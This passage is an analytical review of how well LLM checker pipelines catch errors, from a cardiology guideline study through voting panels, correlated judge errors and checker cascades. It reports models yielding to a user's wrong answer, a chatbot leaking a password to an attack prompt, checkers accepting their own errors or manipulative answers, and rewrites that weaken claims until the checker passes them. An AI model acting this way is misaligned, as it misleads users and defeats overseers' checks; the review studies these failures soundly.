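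The researchers compared four retrieval set-ups. One keeps each table of the guideline whole. Another splits the tables into one passage per recommendation. The other two also use these smaller passages, but one searches only the right guideline and the other searches only the right section of it. The researchers could restrict the search this way because they had recorded where each question came from, information that a deployed system may lack. They ran each set-up three times on each of the 160 questions, for a total of 160 × 4 × 3 = 1,920 pipeline runs, each ending in a final answer.

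### About half of the flags were wrong

On its first pass through the answers, the checker flagged 606 claims as refuted. The audit found that 284 of them (47%) contradicted the guideline, while 235 agreed with it and should have passed. Another 50 were correct according to another source and did not contradict the guideline. The last 37 followed a different edition of the guideline. Masimov and colleagues count only contradictions as real errors, and these made up 45% to 51% of flags, depending on the set-up. Counting every first-pass flag as an error would have roughly doubled the number of errors reported.

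This section uses a broader definition of a grounding error, which includes the 50 unsupported claims and the 37 from another edition. By that definition, 61% of the flags were justified.

Even so, the checker rarely flagged a correct claim. It accepted 14,274 claims, so the 235 mistaken refutations amount to less than 2% of the correct claims it checked. They make up a large share of the flags only because real errors were also rare.

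Some of the human labels may also be wrong. The physician reviewed only the claims that the audit had provisionally marked as contradictions, and moved 3 of 62 distinct claims out of that class. The physician did not review the 235 flagged claims that the audit had called correct and counted as false alarms. When GPT-5.4 later checked the same claims against the same passages, it confirmed 234 of the 284 contradictions, but it also judged 113 of the 235 supposedly correct claims to be wrong. Either both models misread the guideline in the same way or the audit was wrong about some of these claims. If all 113 were real errors, contradictions would make up 66% of the flags instead of 47%.

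Many of the 284 contradictions were repeats of the same errors in different runs and set-ups. The researchers grouped them into 59 distinct errors, which affected 39 of the 160 questions. Twenty-five were wrong numbers, such as a shifted threshold or dose, and 14 changed the strength or logic of a recommendation. Eight gave the wrong grade of recommendation or evidence, six applied a correct statement to the wrong group of patients, and six cited a part of the guideline for something it doesn't contain. Nobody graded the errors by severity, so the catch rate for severe errors is unknown.

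### One run and three runs

A single run caught only 36% to 41% of the 59 distinct errors, depending on the set-up. Three runs together caught 71% to 80%.

| Retrieval set-up | Flags | Real errors among flags | Distinct errors caught per run, on average | Caught in at least one of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tables | 141 | 44.7% | 35.6% | 71% |
| Smaller passages | 154 | 46.8% | 37.9% | 71% |
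| Smaller passages, right guideline | 157 | 45.2% | 37.9% | 73% |
| Smaller passages, right section | 154 | 50.6% | 41.2% | 80% |

Searching only the right section worked best on both counts. Compared with using whole tables, splitting them without that restriction exposed a few more contradictions in each run, but it also produced more false alarms and caught no more distinct errors over three runs.

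Of the errors that a set-up caught across its three runs, most were flagged in only one run, and about 12% were flagged in all three. Masimov and colleagues attribute this to randomness in the models and recommend running the pipeline three times where missed errors matter. Each run cost less than two cents, so three runs cost about five cents per question.

How much this advice helps depends on whether all three runs checked the same initial answer, which the paper leaves unclear. It describes a single initial answer per question in one place, and a single initial answer "within a question and a run" in another. If all three runs checked the same answer, rechecking nearly doubled the catch rate. If each run began with a new answer, some errors were absent from some of the answers, so the single-run figures would understate the checker's ability to catch errors that are present. The gain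 from three runs would also come partly from the generator making different mistakes each time, which doesn't help a reader who receives only one of the answers.

The catch rates are also inflated because the 59 errors include only those flagged by at least one of the twelve passes over a question (four set-ups, three runs each). Errors that all twelve missed aren't in the denominator. For the same reason, it means little that the four set-ups together caught all 59.

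Agreement between the set-ups helped somewhat to identify real errors. Of the 55 distinct claims that all four flagged at some point, 31 (56%) were real errors, compared with 13 of the 50 (26%) that only one flagged. But 18 of the 55 were false alarms, and changing the retrieved passages doesn't help much when the checker misreads the claim itself.

### Rewriting damaged correct claims

When the checker refutes a claim, the generator receives the claim and a one-sentence reason, and is instructed to fix that problem and change nothing else. In 85% to 95% of cases, the loop of rewriting and rechecking ended with no refuted claims, but the answer was not necessarily correct. The generator may have fixed the error, weakened the claim until the checker no longer refuted it, or introduced a different error that the checker missed.

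The audit followed each distinct claim to its final form. The table compares the 59 real errors with the 75 distinct claims that were correct when the checker refuted them.

| Outcome | Real errors | Correct claims wrongly refuted |
|---|---|---|
| Ended correct | 38 | 18 |
| Ended weaker or vaguer | 8 | 17 |
| Rewriting introduced an error | 4 | 15 |
| Generator kept the claim | 1 | 12 |
| Still refuted after three rounds | 6 | 8 |
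| Varied between runs or set-ups | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 59 | 75 |

Correction fixed 38 errors but made 15 correct claims wrong. These new errors start when the checker refutes a claim for a mistaken reason, because the generator can then resolve the objection only by changing something that was right. In 12 cases the generator kept the correct claim anyway. Making a claim vaguer can also be a loss, since a doctor who asks for a threshold needs the number.

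At the end of all 1,920 runs, the checker still refuted 76 claims in the final answers. Of these, 27 had been correct at the start, and the other 49 were genuine errors. Correction had introduced 17 of the errors (35%), 26 were original errors that the loop never fixed, three came from another edition, and three were new.

Correction probably caused more than 17 of the remaining errors. The paper also mentions 44 cases where rewriting introduced an error. At most 17 of these can be among the 49, so at least 27 seem to have ended in a form the checker accepted. If those errors stayed in the final answers, they should be added to the count of remaining errors, which would raise correction's share well above 35%.

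One remedy is to rewrite a claim only if a second model also refutes it. With GPT-5.4 as the second model, this rule would have prevented 20 of the 44 rewrites that damaged claims, but it would have left 50 of the 284 contradictions uncorrected. Whether that is a good trade depends on how severe the two kinds of error are, which the study doesn't measure.

### A blind review of accepted claims

To estimate how many errors the checker had missed, the researchers drew 300 claims that it had labelled as supported on the first pass, 75 from each set-up. GPT-5.4 judged them again using the same prompt and passages, and disputed 11. The physician then reviewed all 11 and a random 89 of the other 289, without seeing either model's verdict. Three of the 11 disputed claims and two of the 89 others were wrong.

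Simply dividing five errors by 100 claims would exaggerate the error rate, because the physician saw every disputed claim but fewer than a third of the others. Weighting each group by its share of the 300 corrects for this:

(289/300 × 2/89) + (11/300 × 3/11) = 3.2%

The 95% interval is wide, from 0.7% to 6.7%, because it is based on only five errors, two of which were the same mistake in different answers. It also doesn't account for any mistakes in the physician's verdicts, and no second clinician reviewed the claims.

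The physician judged whether each claim was clinically correct, not whether the retrieved passages supported it. A true statement that isn't in the guideline would have passed, so the share of grounding errors among the accepted claims could be higher than 3.2%.

### How severe the five errors were

Each of the five errors came from a real guideline, with a boundary or a grade changed. A sample of 100 is too small to show that wholly invented claims never get through. The five errors differ a good deal in their likely consequences.

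The most worrying error concerned exercise. The answer widened the group that the guideline considers safe enough to exercise and added genotypes that the guideline doesn't include. Russo, Gambardella and colleagues (2025), in *Exercise Participation and Rehabilitation in Cardiomyopathies*, warn that intense exercise may trigger fatal heart rhythms in people with dilated cardiomyopathy, especially carriers of certain variants in genes such as LMNA and FLNC. Masimov and colleagues don't name the added genotypes. If they include any of these variants, a doctor who relied on the answer could clear a patient for exercise that might kill them, so the error is best treated as severe.

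Two answers gave the minimum rate for an atrial high-rate episode as 175 beats per minute instead of 170, likely from an older edition of the guideline. *Atrial High-Rate Episodes and Subclinical Atrial Fibrillation* (Griffith Brookles, De Ponti and colleagues, 2024) gives the ESC's earlier definition as a rate above 175 and lists studies with cut-offs from 170 to 220. It also reports that the earlier guideline based the decision to consider anticoagulants on the length of an episode, with a cut-off of 24 hours. The current ESC guideline on atrial fibrillation (2024) adds that someone must inspect the recorded episodes, because some are false positives, and that treatment requires confirmation by an electrocardiogram. A doctor who used 175 might overlook an episode at 172, but the error is probably not severe because few treatment decisions would depend on that difference.

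A fourth claim gave a target for systolic blood pressure that left out 130 mmHg, although the guideline's range includes it. The guideline is probably the 2021 prevention guideline, whose target for patients under 70 is 120 to 130, according to an ESC summary. In 2024 the ESC introduced a target of 120 to 129 for most patients on treatment, so the claim contradicts the designated source but matches newer advice. The error isn't severe, because a difference of 1 mmHg at the edge of the range would rarely matter to a patient.

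The last claim raised a recommendation from ESC Class IIa ("should be considered") to Class I ("is recommended"). Such a change is severe if the treatment carries risks worth weighing, but Masimov and colleagues don't identify the treatment. Advice to lose weight would do little harm at either grade, but an invasive procedure could be harmful. The 2024 guideline made the same change for catheter ablation, a procedure that destroys small areas of heart tissue, as a first treatment for intermittent atrial fibrillation. That change was based on new evidence, unlike one a model makes by mistake.

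So one of the five errors was probably severe, three were probably not, and one could be either. A single severe error gives only a very rough rate. If the exercise claim was among the 11 disputed ones, the estimated rate is about 0.3% of accepted claims. If it was in the random sample of 89, the rate is about 1.1%. With seven or eight accepted claims per answer, those rates would mean one severe error in about every 40 answers or every 12, respectively.

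### What the 1.7% leaves out

Masimov and colleagues report that the pipeline reduced the share of final answers with genuine errors to 1.7%, or 32 of 1,920. Those 32 answers contained the 49 genuine errors described above. But they counted an error only if the checker was still refuting it when the loop ended, so the figure excludes wrong claims that the checker accepted.

The reported rate is therefore a poor guide to the error rate among accepted answers. If the pipeline had withheld every answer that still contained a refuted claim, it would have removed all 32 answers, along with some whose only refuted claims were false alarms, and the reported rate would have fallen to zero. Readers would still have received every wrong claim that the checker had accepted.

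The blind review gives a better estimate of how many errors would reach readers. At a 3.2% error rate, about 452 of the 14,274 accepted claims would be wrong, with a range from 95 to 963. That is about 0.24 per answer over 1,920 runs. If the errors were scattered at random, roughly one answer in five would contain at least one, about twelve times the reported share. Even the lowest estimate, 95, is almost double the 49 that the researchers counted.

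The sample came only from claims that the checker had labelled as supported on the first pass, so the projection doesn't cover "unverifiable" claims, which the pipeline also lets through, or text that the generator rewrote later. The same initial answer went through all four set-ups, so the projection also counts repeats and there were fewer than 452 distinct mistakes. The repetition doesn't affect the average per answer.

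The claim that the pipeline reduced errors "by roughly an order of magnitude" has a similar problem. It compares 284 wrong claims at the first check with 32 final answers. The number of wrong claims fell from 284 to 49, a factor of about six instead of nine. Both comparisons also start from the errors the checker caught, and adding the estimated number it missed makes the improvement much smaller.

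| | Lowest estimate | Central estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims accepted at the first check | 95 | 452 | 963 |
| Wrong claims accepted per answer | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Share of all wrong claims that the checker flagged | 75% | 39% | 23% |
| Reduction in wrong claims after correction | 62% | 32% | 19% |

These figures are approximate because they combine the audit's contradictions with the physician's clinical errors and assume that accepted errors stayed in the answer. That assumption is reasonable for most of the errors, since the checker refuted nothing in at least two thirds of the answers and the pipeline released those unchanged. The last row also omits the 27 or more harmful rewrites that the checker seems to have accepted. Including them would make the reduction slightly smaller still.

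The central estimate is that the pipeline removed only about a third of the wrong claims, mainly because the checker's catch rate was about 39%. A stronger model might do better than GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025 that the researchers chose mainly because checking used most of the text they had to pay for. The range from 23% to 75% is too wide to conclude much more than that many errors got through.

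### Where a physician's review pays most

A physician can't read every accepted claim but can read the ones on which two models disagree. In the blind review, 27% of the disputed claims were wrong, compared with 2% of the others. Out of every 1,000 accepted claims, GPT-5.4 would dispute about 37, and about 10 of those would be wrong. The physician would have to read more than 300 randomly chosen accepted claims to find that many errors. Getting GPT-5.4's second opinion cost less than a cent per claim.

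The 27% comes from only 11 claims, and the 95% interval runs from 10% to 57%. Even the lower bound is more than four times the rate among the other claims, though that rate is uncertain too.

However, reading the disputed claims still leaves most of the errors in place. Masimov and colleagues suggest that a second model could intercept the majority of them, because GPT-5.4 refuted three of the five and called a fourth unverifiable. But they do not account for how they drew the sample. The three errors that GPT-5.4 refuted were the only ones among its 11 disputed claims. The two it let pass came from a sample of 89 out of 289 claims, so they represent six or seven errors. On that basis, GPT-5.4 refuted only about a third of the errors the checker had missed. A physician who read all 37 disputed claims would lower the error rate from 3.2% to about 2.2%.

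GPT-5.4 also wrote the answers, so it may tend to accept its own mistakes. A model from another developer might dispute more of them. An ordinary program could also help with errors like these five. Masimov and colleagues estimate that comparing numbers and phrases such as "is recommended" would have stopped four of the five, if the search had retrieved the right passage.

### Errors left after a model and a person have both checked

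Human review misses errors too. *Dual Optimal* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset for training language models to disagree with users who are wrong without becoming cold or evasive. Each item contains an invented scenario, a good response and several responses that each have one deliberate flaw. GPT-4.1-nano, an even smaller model than the cardiology checker, screened every item for consistency. Graduate students then reviewed 1,700 items and accepted 91.2%.

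Another student and another language model, GLM-5-Turbo, separately audited a random sample of the accepted items. The student found "good" responses that distorted facts from their own scenario, the problem closest to a grounding error, in 3.5% of items, and the model found them in 7.4%. The student also found unrealistic scenarios in 2.4% of items and badly made flawed responses in 4.9%, while the model found them in 5.6% and 8.8%. An item can have more than one of these problems, so on the student's figures between 4.9% and 10.8% of accepted items were defective.

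The model reported more errors than the student on every criterion. Wang and colleagues trust the student's figures and conclude that the model was oversensitive. The cardiology audit makes this plausible, since so many of that checker's flags were false. But a student who overlooked errors would have produced the same pattern, and nobody examined the items where the two disagreed.

The figures also allow a rough estimate of the share of defective items the graduate students caught. They rejected about 149 items, and by the later student's count, between 76 and 168 of the items they accepted were defective. If every rejection was justified, they caught between 47% and 66% of the defective items, or between 31% and 52% using GLM-5-Turbo's counts.

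## Whether adding checkers removes more errors

The cardiology checker flagged only 39% of the wrong claims it saw, by the central estimate, although three runs caught more of the known errors than one. One remedy for a weak checker is to add others. The checkers can vote on each answer, each can have a veto, or the generator can keep writing new answers until enough checkers approve one. How well this works depends mostly on whether the checkers miss the same errors.

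### The argument for many checkers

The argument's first premise is that each checker accepts a wrong answer less than half the time. The second is that the checkers' mistakes are independent, so if one checker accepts a wrong answer, the next is no more likely to accept it. If both premises hold, a majority vote is wrong less often as the panel grows. The Marquis de Condorcet published a version of this result for juries in 1785.

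Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, apply the argument to language models. If each of K judges accepts a wrong answer with probability q, and q is below one half, the chance that a majority accepts it is at most:

e^(−2K(½ − q)²)

Each extra judge shrinks this bound by the same factor, so the error rate falls exponentially. If q is 25%, the exact chance of a wrong majority is 4.9% with nine judges and 1.2% with 17.

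To test the formula, Rautenberg and Schippkus had a small model extract words from short texts and then simulated judges that each reversed the correct verdict at random 25% of the time. The results matched the formula, but because the simulation made the judges independent, this confirms the algebra and provides no evidence about real judges.

They expect independence in practice because each call to a judge starts with a fresh context, so no judge sees another's verdict. This makes the random part of each verdict independent, but it doesn't change the model's tendency to accept a particular answer. Suppose a model accepts a quarter of all wrong answers, and always the same quarter. On average it is much better than chance, yet 17 copies of it will unanimously accept every answer in that quarter. The first premise therefore has to hold for every answer, not only on average. Asking the same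 model again removes only the errors that vary from call to call.

### Regenerating until enough checkers approve

*A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) combines voting with regeneration. The generator writes an answer, and n checkers vote on it separately. If at least k approve, the system releases the answer. Otherwise it discards the answer and the generator writes a new one from scratch, repeating until one passes.

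Watts and Sokol offer two ways to predict the failure rate, which is the share of released answers that are bad. The first estimator needs four measurements: the share of the generator's answers that are bad (b), the chance that one checker approves a good answer (a_g) or a bad one (a_b), and the cost of one check relative to the cost of writing one answer (c). If the votes are independent, a good answer passes with probability:

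p_g = Σ C(n, i) · a_g^i · (1 − a_g)^(n − i), summed from i = k to i = n

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i checkers from n. Replacing a_g with a_b gives p_b, the probability that a bad answer passes. Then:

failure rate = b·p_b / [b·p_b + (1 − b)·p_g]

average cost = (1 + n·c) / [b·p_b + (1 − b)·p_g]

The failure rate is another notation for the error rate among accepted answers. The cost formula divides the cost of one attempt by the chance that the attempt passes, and expresses the result as a multiple of the cost of one unchecked answer.

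This estimator treats all bad answers as equally easy to spot. In reality some are more convincing than others, and those are the ones that get released. The second estimator allows for this. It takes a sample of M answers, has many checkers vote on each to measure its own approval rate, and uses that rate to calculate p_j, the chance that answer j passes:

failure rate = (sum of p_j over the bad answers) / (sum of p_j over all M answers)

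average cost = (1 + n·c) / (average of p_j over all M answers)

Watts and Sokol tried the system on two tasks. In one, GPT-4o-mini solved a short algebra problem, almost always correctly. A scripted user then insisted on a wrong answer, and the model gave a wrong answer in 62 of 100 trials. In the other, a customer service chatbot running on GPT-3.5 had instructions never to reveal a password, but it did so in 11 of 50 trials when given a particular attack prompt. Models of the same class checked the answers. Watts and Sokol then ran the system with n = 6 and k = 4 until it had released 1,000 answers on each task.

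| | Algebra | Password |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers without checking | 62% | 22% |
| Chance that one checker approves a bad answer | 20.6% | 18.4% |
| Chance that one checker approves a good answer | 72.9% | 95.3% |
| Failure rate predicted by the first estimator | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Failure rate predicted by the second estimator | 17.2% | 4.2% |
| Measured failure rate (95% interval) | 15.6% (13.4–17.8%) | 3.2% (2.3–4.5%) |

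The predictions were good given how little data they used. On the password task, the first estimator was slightly too optimistic, as expected if some bad answers were more convincing than others.

However, the experiments probably required three approvals out of six, rather than the stated four. The first estimator gives the reported failure rates of 15.5% and 2.2% with a threshold of three, but 3.7% and 0.35% with a threshold of four. On the algebra task, the system released 42% of the answers it generated, close to the 43% expected with three approvals and well above the 31% expected with four. The predictions would still agree with the measurements, but anyone adopting the method would need to recalculate the rates for their own threshold.

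### One failure in a trillion

Watts and Sokol also use their two estimators to predict the cost of much lower failure rates. By the first estimator, the system could reach one failure in a trillion at 50 times the cost of an unchecked answer on the algebra task and 41 times on the password task. The second, more cautious estimator gives 109 and 160 times. These figures are extrapolated from a linear trend in which, with the best choices of n and k, each tenfold reduction in failures adds about the same amount to the cost.

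The lowest failure rate Watts and Sokol measured was 3.2%, more than 30 billion times the extrapolated rate of one in a trillion. No practical experiment could check the extrapolated rate, because a system failing that rarely would release about a trillion answers for each failure. The figure therefore depends on the proof, which assumes that, of all the answers the generator might write, the one checkers approve most often is good. They acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee this when there are so many possible answers.

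A rare exception would make the extrapolation wrong. Suppose one in 10,000 of the chatbot's replies leaks the password in a way that checkers approve as readily as a good reply. A sample of 50 replies would almost certainly not include one. But since 78% of the replies are good, the failure rate could never fall below about one in 7,800, however many checkers voted.

Each experiment also used a single question or attack. Across many questions, the generator will sometimes tend to produce a wrong answer that the checkers tend to accept, and the pipeline will then regenerate until that answer appears. According to Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, with unlimited attempts the share of released answers that are correct approaches the checker's precision, which is the share of its accepted answers that are correct. Regeneration gives the reader an answer where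 the pipeline would otherwise have withheld one, but it can't remove the wrong answers that the checkers accept.

### Nine judges worth two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested whether real judges are independent. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first entailed the second, contradicted it or did neither. A checker does essentially the same task when it compares a claim with a source. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted the majority label as correct.

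Kohli measured how far the judges' errors coincided and converted the result into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

In this formula, k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. Nine judges are equivalent to nine independent votes if φ is 0 and to one vote if φ is 1. On the main set of 1,000 items φ was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with errors this similar would bring the total closer to 1/φ, or about 2.6 votes, but never above it.

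The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. If the judges had the same individual error patterns but made their errors independently, the panel would have reached about 94%. On two other sets of items the panel did worse than its best member, scoring 77.7% against 84.2% on one and 88.7% against 91.2% on the other. An extra judge can also lower the panel's accuracy. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, raised accuracy on the main set by 1.3 percentage points.

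All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. On 29 of the 51, they all chose the same wrong label. A pipeline that accepted only unanimous verdicts would have kept 319 items and been wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% if the judges had been independent. A unanimous vote is therefore not enough to rule out an error. Disagreement was more informative, since the majority was wrong on 37% of the items where the judges disagreed, so a split vote is a good reason to refer a claim to a person.

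Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people chose the same label. It was worth 1.99 votes on a different task with clearer right answers, choosing the better of two responses.

Comparing the vote with the best judge also slightly overstates how well a single judge would do in practice, because a team without labelled data can't know which judge is best. The average judge was right on 67.5% of the main items, so voting does protect against choosing a weak one.

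Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness barely changed the number of effective votes, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Kohli also tried giving more weight to accurate judges and inferring each judge's error pattern from the votes. Apart from one method that gave unstable results, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges.

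### How widely models share errors

Shared errors are also common outside this panel. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers that hundreds of models gave to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

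Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. Replacing every checker with a stronger one may therefore reduce errors but make the remaining ones more alike.

Some of this agreement could arise because certain wrong options are more tempting than others. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) accounted for this by using other models' answers to estimate how hard each question was and how tempting each wrong option was. Many pairs among the 18 models tested still failed together more often than expected, including recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

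A judge's approval of another model's answers was less reliable when the two tended to fail on the same questions. Kuai and colleagues raised the accuracy of a three-judge panel from 84.7% to 88.2% by giving such judges less weight. Weighting the judges by accuracy alone reached 88.1%, so most of the gain didn't depend on measuring shared failures.

An average correlation can also understate the risk that an error gets past every checker, because it describes pairs of checkers and not the whole panel. For example, three checkers might review four errors, with each checker missing two and any two checkers missing exactly one of the same errors. If every pair misses the same error, no checker catches it. If each pair misses a different error, each of the four errors is caught by at least one checker. The correlation between any two checkers is the same in both cases.

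*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that no method that picks one of a panel's answers can be right when every member is wrong. When 67 models answered 330 mathematics problems, all of them failed on 17, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.1%. Seventeen is a small count, and these models were solving problems rather than checking answers, but the limit applies to both tasks. For Kohli's nine judges, it caps the accuracy of any voting rule at 94.9%.

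### Checks in series

Many pipelines give each checker a veto instead of taking a vote, so an answer has to pass every check in turn. If the checks are independent and each accepts 30% of wrong answers, two checks let through 9% of wrong answers and five let through 0.24%.

Correlation undermines this calculation because each check changes the mix of errors that reach the next one. Suppose 100 answers are wrong, 50 with obvious errors and 50 with subtle ones. Each check has a 10% chance of accepting an obvious error and a 50% chance of accepting a subtle one, so it would accept about 30% of all 100. The first check lets through about 5 obvious errors and 25 subtle ones. The second accepts about 13 of these 30, or 43%, because most of them are subtle.

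Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, turns this idea into a general theory. Let α be the chance that a check accepts a particular wrong answer. It varies from one wrong answer to another, and the share of wrong answers that survive k checks is the average of α^k, written m_k. If a share p of answers is correct before checking and correct answers always pass, then:

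error rate among accepted answers = (1 − p)·m_k / [p + (1 − p)·m_k]

Han's illustrative example assumes that half of the answers are correct, that α averages 0.3, and that two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. Han has tested the theory only on simulated data and has not yet measured the correlation in a real pipeline. The second column below follows from the same assumptions.

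| Number of checks | Surviving errors that the last check accepts | Wrong among accepted answers | Wrong if checks were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 51% | 13% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 62% | 8.7% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 74% | 4.7% | 0.24% |
| 10 | 86% | 1.8% | 0.0006% |

The first check removes exactly as many errors as the simple calculation predicts, so testing a single check can't reveal the problem. After five checks, the actual error rate is about 20 times the predicted rate. In this example, once there are many checks, doubling their number only reduces the error rate to about a third.

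Errors that every check accepts set a floor under the error rate. If they make up a share u of all wrong answers, the error rate among accepted answers can't fall below:

(1 − p)·u / [p + (1 − p)·u]

If 50 of 1,000 answers are severely wrong and no check can detect 5 of those 50, a pipeline with unlimited checks and no false alarms still releases 955 answers, of which 5 (0.52%) are severely wrong. A single check that catches 90% of the severe errors and raises no false alarms achieves the same rate. Adding other checks doesn't lower that rate if they can't detect the remaining 10% either.

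Further checks can also raise the error rate, because real checks reject some correct answers. In a second example, Han assumes that each check accepts 67% of correct answers on average and 30% of wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct rises from 69.0% after one check to 78.7% after five, then falls to 75.1% after ten and 62.3% after twenty. Few correct answers are almost certain to pass every time, but more of the wrong ones are, so a long series of checks eventually removes correct answers faster than wrong ones. If the checks were independent, the share of accepted answers that are correct would keep rising towards 100%.

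Watts and Sokol's formula shows that rejecting good answers more often raises the failure rate even with regeneration, because a larger share of the answers that eventually pass will be bad. This contradicts Han's suggestion that regeneration avoids the harm because a wrongly rejected answer only requires another attempt. Requiring only k approvals out of n is a better safeguard than regeneration, because one mistaken rejection then can't block a good answer.

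A team can estimate the correlation for its own pipeline by running a checker twice on a set of known wrong answers. If s is the share of verdicts that accept, and d is the share of answers accepted both times, then:

correlation = (d − s²) / [s(1 − s)]

For example, if a checker is run twice on each wrong answer, accepts 30% of the time, and accepts both times on 15.3% of the answers, the correlation between its two verdicts is (0.153 − 0.09) / 0.21 = 0.3. The wrong answers must come from the pipeline's own generator, because a checker that is good at spotting planted errors may still often miss the errors this generator tends to make.

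The floor is much harder to measure than the correlation. In Han's simulations, five verdicts per answer could barely distinguish errors that a checker always accepts from errors it accepts 97% of the time, while 50 verdicts could. The difference matters because enough further checks would remove the errors that the checker accepts 97% of the time, but never those it always accepts.

### Making checks less alike

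Since repeating similar checks soon stops helping, a pipeline gains more from checks that fail on different errors. The checker can, for example, examine different evidence. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied six models that answered questions about medical images and then judged their own answers. On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers. Hiding the first answer and asking the model to solve the problem again helped little, since 79% of the new answers repeated the original error or were compatible with it.

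Jin and colleagues got better results by asking a narrower question. In their method, the model first answers the original question again without seeing its first answer. If the two answers differ, it identifies a visual detail that would decide between them. A fresh call then reports that detail from the image without seeing either answer, and another call decides which answer the report supports. The pipeline keeps the original answer only if the report supports it. This reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best alternative that judged without seeing the answer. In an earlier version of the test, the approach withdrew 24% of mistaken acceptances but also 12% of correct ones.

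Jin and colleagues used small models and images, so the size of the gain may not carry over to text. For the cardiology error, the equivalent would be to ask a checker for the guideline's minimum rate without showing it the figure 175, and then compare the two numbers. *VeriHarness* (2026) makes a similar case for looking up a source or repeating a calculation. The generator could have done either of these, but a checker can concentrate on the one claim in doubt, which explains how a model can sometimes catch its own errors.

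Programs and language models make different mistakes as checkers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that programs with fixed rules reject correct answers in unexpected formats, while language models can approve empty or manipulative answers. The survey covers checkers used to reward models during training, but the difference should also hold in a review pipeline.

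The *HALLMARK* study of bibliography entries offers more direct evidence. A program and GPT-5.1 together caught more bad entries than GPT-5.1 alone, with about a tenth of the false alarms. But programs can check only what they can extract and test. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026), which describes automatic checks that run while a model is reasoning, notes that such checks can wrongly reject a claim that holds only under the problem's assumptions. For example, a program might reject the statement that the square root of x² is x, even though x is positive in the problem. Failed extraction and time limits also leave some claims unchecked.

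People's errors seem to overlap less than models' errors do. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. The estimate for people is probably too high, because the correct label was the majority view of the same annotators. It also treats annotators as interchangeable, so it can't show whether particular people share the same blind spots. Ten people also cost far more than ten models, and as in the cardiology audit, their time is best used on claims on which the models disagree.

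The evidence for using other model families is mixed, partly because it concerns two relationships. One is between the checker and the generator, where using different families clearly helps. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found the largest gains when the checker and generator came from different families, and the smallest when a model checked itself. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers. In Jin's study, all six models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it themselves. The odds were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher, after adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were.

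Checkers can also miss errors for reasons other than self-preference. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult mathematics, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were both worst at catching errors in Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions. Stronger generators seem to make errors that are harder for any checker to detect.

A difference in model family matters less between the checkers themselves. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation between errors was about 0.44 for judges from the same family and 0.39 for judges from different families. Each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from different families. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the number of effective votes from 2.18 to 1.93.

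*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared pairs of reviews by the same model with pairs by different models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), then planted 150 errors in them. Two separate reviews by the same model found 64 of the errors (42.7%), while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%). The mixed pair may have found more because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer, rather than because it came from a second model family. On the 29 pieces where a comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be chance.

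The mixed pair also found fewer errors than two independent reviews would have. Its reviews found 56 and 64 errors separately, and independent reviews with those catch rates would have found about 96 between them. All these counts come from an automatic matching program whose output Song did not check by hand. The program could credit a reviewer for pointing to the right line without identifying the error.

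Using a different developer's model as the reviewer also does not make up for that model being less capable. In Song's test, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model used as the outside reviewer, found 20% to 24% of the planted errors per review, while a fresh review by the model that had written the material found 27%.

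## Errors introduced by repeated revision

Revision can add errors to a text, as the cardiology pipeline did when it turned correct claims into wrong ones. A checker that only votes or vetoes can't do this, since it leaves the text unchanged. The risk grows when a pipeline revises the same text several times, because each round starts from the last round's output, and a new error stays in the text until a later round repairs it.

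Drift over passes is a change in a text's errors from one revision pass to the next that is larger than the variation seen when nothing has changed. A model update can also cause drift, even in a pipeline that never revises its outputs.

### Rejecting, rewriting and regenerating

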